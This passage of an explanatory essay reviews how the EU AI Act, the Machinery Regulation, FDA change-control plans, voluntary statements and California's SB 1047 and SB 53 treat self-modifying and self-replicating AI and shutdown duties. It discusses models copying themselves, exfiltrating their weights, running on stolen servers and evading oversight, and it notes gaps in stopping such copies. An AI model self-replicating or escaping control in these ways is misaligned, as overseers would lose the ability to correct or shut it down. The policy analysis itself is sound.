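The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, deals with self-modification more directly. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of the six categories of machinery that need an assessment by an outside body involve "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning that performs a safety function. The regulation also requires control systems to keep self-evolving machinery within its defined task and movement space, allow people to correct it at all times, and record safety-related decisions. However, Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so manufacturers may disagree about which machines it covers.

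### When the EU rules apply

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. ISO/IEC already has a specification on controllability, but following it is voluntary.

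Under the amendments, the Commission must also write requirements equivalent to Articles 14 and 15 into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Robots and factory machines will therefore have to meet these requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead of directly under the AI Act.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It's uncertain how this affects a system that changes itself. If an agent sold in 2027 rewrites its own tools in 2028, the provider may argue that the design hasn't changed, because it always included the ability to write tools.

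### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a manufacturer to make a new submission before significantly changing a medical device, which would be impractical for software retrained every few months. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve a set of future changes together with the original device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) says such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

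Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that such a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. Suppose the FDA has authorised a company's software for detecting bleeding in brain scans, on evidence that it finds at least 90% of bleeds, and the company wants to retrain it every three months.

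| Part of the plan | What this company might write |
|---|---|
| Modifications | We will retrain the model's weights on new scans. We will not add other diseases, patient groups or types of scanner. |
| Method | We will test each new version on 500 scans that show bleeds and that we never use for training. We will release it only if it finds at least 462 of them. A second test will limit false alarms. |
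| Impact | Retraining might improve the average but make the software worse at finding small bleeds. We will report those results separately and keep the old version if they decline. |

The company asks for 462 rather than 450 to allow for luck. A version that really finds only 90% of bleeds would find 462 or more about 4% of the time. But the plan covers many versions. Over three years there would be 12 tests, and if every version were only that good, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

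1 − 0.96^12 ≈ 39%.

Requiring 468 instead of 462 would bring this below 5%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* uses the same kind of error budget for a whole series of changes. The company also needs fresh scans from time to time, because versions it selects on the same 500 scans may gradually suit those scans better than new patients.

The FDA approves a plan for changes to a device without knowing what the next version's weights will be. The plan contains a forecast that every released version will stay within stated bounds and a procedure for holding back versions that fail. These are the forecast and prevention conditions from Arm's view of control, applied to one device. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan limits the company. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the company can then make the covered changes without a new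 application for each one. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission.

The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance works similarly, but the FDA examines manufacturers' plans itself, while many EU providers will assess their own. The FDA's method is safer when a system's maker has a financial interest in approving the next change.

Both methods suit retraining better than open-ended self-improvement. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents invented editing tools that nobody had listed in advance. A plan could allow any change to an agent's code that passes a fixed set of tests, but those tests would have to cover every property that matters, including whether the agent refuses harmful requests.

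### Self-replication and loss of control in EU law

*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" among the risks from general-purpose models. It also mentions unintended problems of control. A recital explains the purpose of a law but imposes no duty by itself.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must therefore consider self-replication as a possible systemic risk, but Article 55 neither forbids a model that can copy itself nor specifies an off switch. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose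 models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication, self-improvement and the creation of other AI systems among the possible sources. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to deciding in advance how much risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, they must take this into account when deciding whether to keep developing or offering it. They also agree to report serious security breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies out its own weights.

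Signing is voluntary, but Sidley Austin's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that providers can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act, which gives them a practical reason to sign. A provider that doesn't sign must meet Article 55 another way. In either case the company sets its own limits, so two companies could accept different levels of risk from equally capable models.

### Statements and company thresholds

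Researchers asked for stricter limits in the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. Under principle 22, systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle doesn't specify the measures, so almost any developer could claim to follow it.

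In a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The proposal covers making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

This limit applies to what a system can do, so a system could breach it without escaping. In the Fudan experiment, people approved the systems' self-copying but didn't help with the steps, which suggests the systems already had an ability the statement rules out. The statement is harder to apply to self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment as a whole but not each change to its code. If approving the whole run is enough, the limit permits thousands of changes that nobody has examined;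 otherwise, people have to review each change as fast as the system produces them.

Governments and companies took up the subject in Seoul two months later. A ministerial statement identified autonomous replication without explicit human approval as one way AI could evade oversight and cause severe harm. Separately, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Neither document is legally binding, and the companies choose their own thresholds.

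OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, shows what such thresholds look like. It has two for self-improvement:

- A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.
- It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an improvement equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

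In its framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. That threshold involves making research five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to do 80% of the work instantly to achieve this, so the threshold is far beyond a system that helps with most tasks. The framework also lists autonomous replication as a subject for research, but sets no thresholds for it.

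With thresholds of this kind, a company commits to stopping at a level that it defines and usually measures itself. People can disagree about whether a model has reached that level, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California nearly required a shutdown mechanism for the largest AI models. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down promptly and completely, a written safety protocol and an outside auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) adds that the protocol would have had to describe when the developer would carry out a full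 shutdown and how it would test derivatives, the modified versions of the model.

A written rule of this kind might have helped Knight Capital's staff. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which addresses the problem of stopping in a safe state.

Critics objected that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. A duty to stop every copy would therefore have made publishing the weights of a covered model almost impossible. The legislature limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) describes a version of the bill that limited the reporting duty in the same way, to incidents involving derivatives "within the control of the developer".

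This made the duty feasible but left out the hardest case. If a model copied itself to a stolen server, the developer would probably not control that copy. The developer could then comply fully by shutting down everything on its own computers, while the copy kept running.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He left open a California law but wrote that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's written safety plan and strengthened protection for employees who report dangers,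 but it dropped the compulsory shutdown mechanism and the outside audits. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans and incident reports.

### What the rules can guarantee

| Rule or statement | Who follows it | Is it binding? | Must there be a way to stop the system? | Does it cover self-modification or copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Neither explicitly |
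| AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Self-modification |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machinery | From January 2027 | Yes, with some exceptions | Self-modification |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Not explicitly | Both, as possible systemic risks |
| Code of Practice | Companies that sign | No, but it helps them comply with Article 55 | Not explicitly | Both, as sources of loss of control |
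| FDA change plans | Device makers that choose to have one | Yes, once authorised | No | Planned changes |
| Asilomar principle 22 and Beijing statement | Nobody in particular | No | No | Both |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | No | No | Only through the companies' own thresholds |
| SB 1047 | Nobody, after the veto | No | Yes | Derivatives and copies that the developer controls |
| SB 53 | Large developers in California | Since January 2026 | No | Neither explicitly, but some losses of control need a report |

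A stop procedure that passes an assessment under the AI Act should work in the version the assessor examined. The result remains reliable for later versions only if the system can't alter the stop mechanism, or if someone retests it after each relevant change. A regulator could require both, and could also require the deployer to run drills of the procedure. Drills would measure how long people take to respond, which inspecting the mechanism does not.

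The rules can also ensure that somebody is responsible. A deployer must name competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and the system must record events automatically. Investigators can use these records to find out which version was running and who was supervising it, if the system could not edit them.

Compliance doesn't ensure that people will judge a situation correctly or act in time. Firms may also fail to comply. Knight Capital was already subject to a federal rule that required brokers to have controls against orders beyond preset limits, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. The SEC penalised Knight after the losses, too late to stop the orders, though a penalty gives other firms a reason to improve their controls.

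An order to a developer also cannot stop copies that other people hold. The AI Office can order some AI systems withdrawn from the market or recalled. This works when companies obey, but it does not stop somebody who secretly keeps a downloaded model, or remove a copy whose location nobody knows. One missed copy may be enough to restart the spread.

Authorities might have more success with the companies that rent out computers, because every copy needs a computer to run. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. The duty concerned training, so it might not have applied to a finished model running on a few rented machines. Extending it to such models would require a way to recognise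 an unauthorised copy among many ordinary programs, and would still miss copies on private computers.
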